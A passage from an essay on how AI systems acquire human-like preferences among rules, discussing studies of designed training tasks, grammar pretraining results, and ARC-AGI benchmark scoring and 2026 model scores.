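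Designed tasks may fail to teach the intended bias. Kumar and colleagues trained networks to play a tile game on boards that followed rules such as symmetry. They also made statistical imitations of these boards by training another network to predict each hidden tile from the rest of the board, then using it to redraw random boards one tile at a time. The game-playing networks still did slightly better on the imitations than on the boards that followed the rules. Their practice boards fitted both the rule and its statistical side effects, so more of them would not have taught the networks to prefer the rule. People did better than the networks on the rule-based boards for seven of the eight kinds of rule, without any training on those boards.

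General pretraining can make designed tasks much more effective. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested two language models on translating sentences from an English-like language into a formal notation. Some of the models were first trained on a language with the same grammar but entirely different words. The final training set contained sentences with clauses nested at most two levels deep, while the test included sentences with up to 12 levels.

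| Earlier practice | T5 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| Same grammar, different words | 71.9% | 47.9% |
| Output grammar with its word order reversed, different words | 16.0% | 8.1% |

The models must have learned something about the grammar itself, since they could not reuse the words, and practice with the wrong output grammar did not help. An and colleagues found that general pretraining was critical to this ability, and that larger models and more data improved it. The final training set still did not teach the full grammar, so the models had to get the missing information from the practice language, which people had designed to contain it.

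### Puzzles built around human assumptions

The ARC puzzles, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, test whether a system shares some basic human assumptions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet listed the "core knowledge" that solvers are supposed to need, such as ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry. Like Marcus's four binary numbers, a few pairs of grids always fit many rules, and the accepted answer follows the one that people find natural. A system therefore needs to favour the same rules as people to score well.

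AI systems have now largely solved the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. The winning system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

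ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring. On each level, a system earns

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent.

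| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The adapter lets a model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the standard set-up passes on only the notes the model saves. The adapter contains no knowledge of any particular game. Strategies hand-built for specific games have done much worse on new ones. With one such strategy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on the game the strategy's designers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

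Hand-built core knowledge saves a lot of computation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver with no neural network. It uses hand-written detectors for core knowledge to guide its search for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, and people can read all of its reasoning. Combining it with the neural network that won in 2025 gave 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. By the end of 2026, the best systems scored far higher than both, as Sutton would have predicted, but without a comparable guarantee that people can read their reasoning.

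The results partly support Marcus too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan ahead. This resembles the explicit, updatable model of the world that Marcus thought robust AI would need, except that Astra constructed it itself instead of having it built in. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

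These systems must have acquired something close to people's preferences among rules, but the scores don't show how. Human-written text is one likely source, and practice on similar puzzles may be another. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and that its makers could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that they used the actual test. On Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. If specially designed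 games account for part of its gain, people supplied part of the preference, much as Lake and Baroni did with invented languages.
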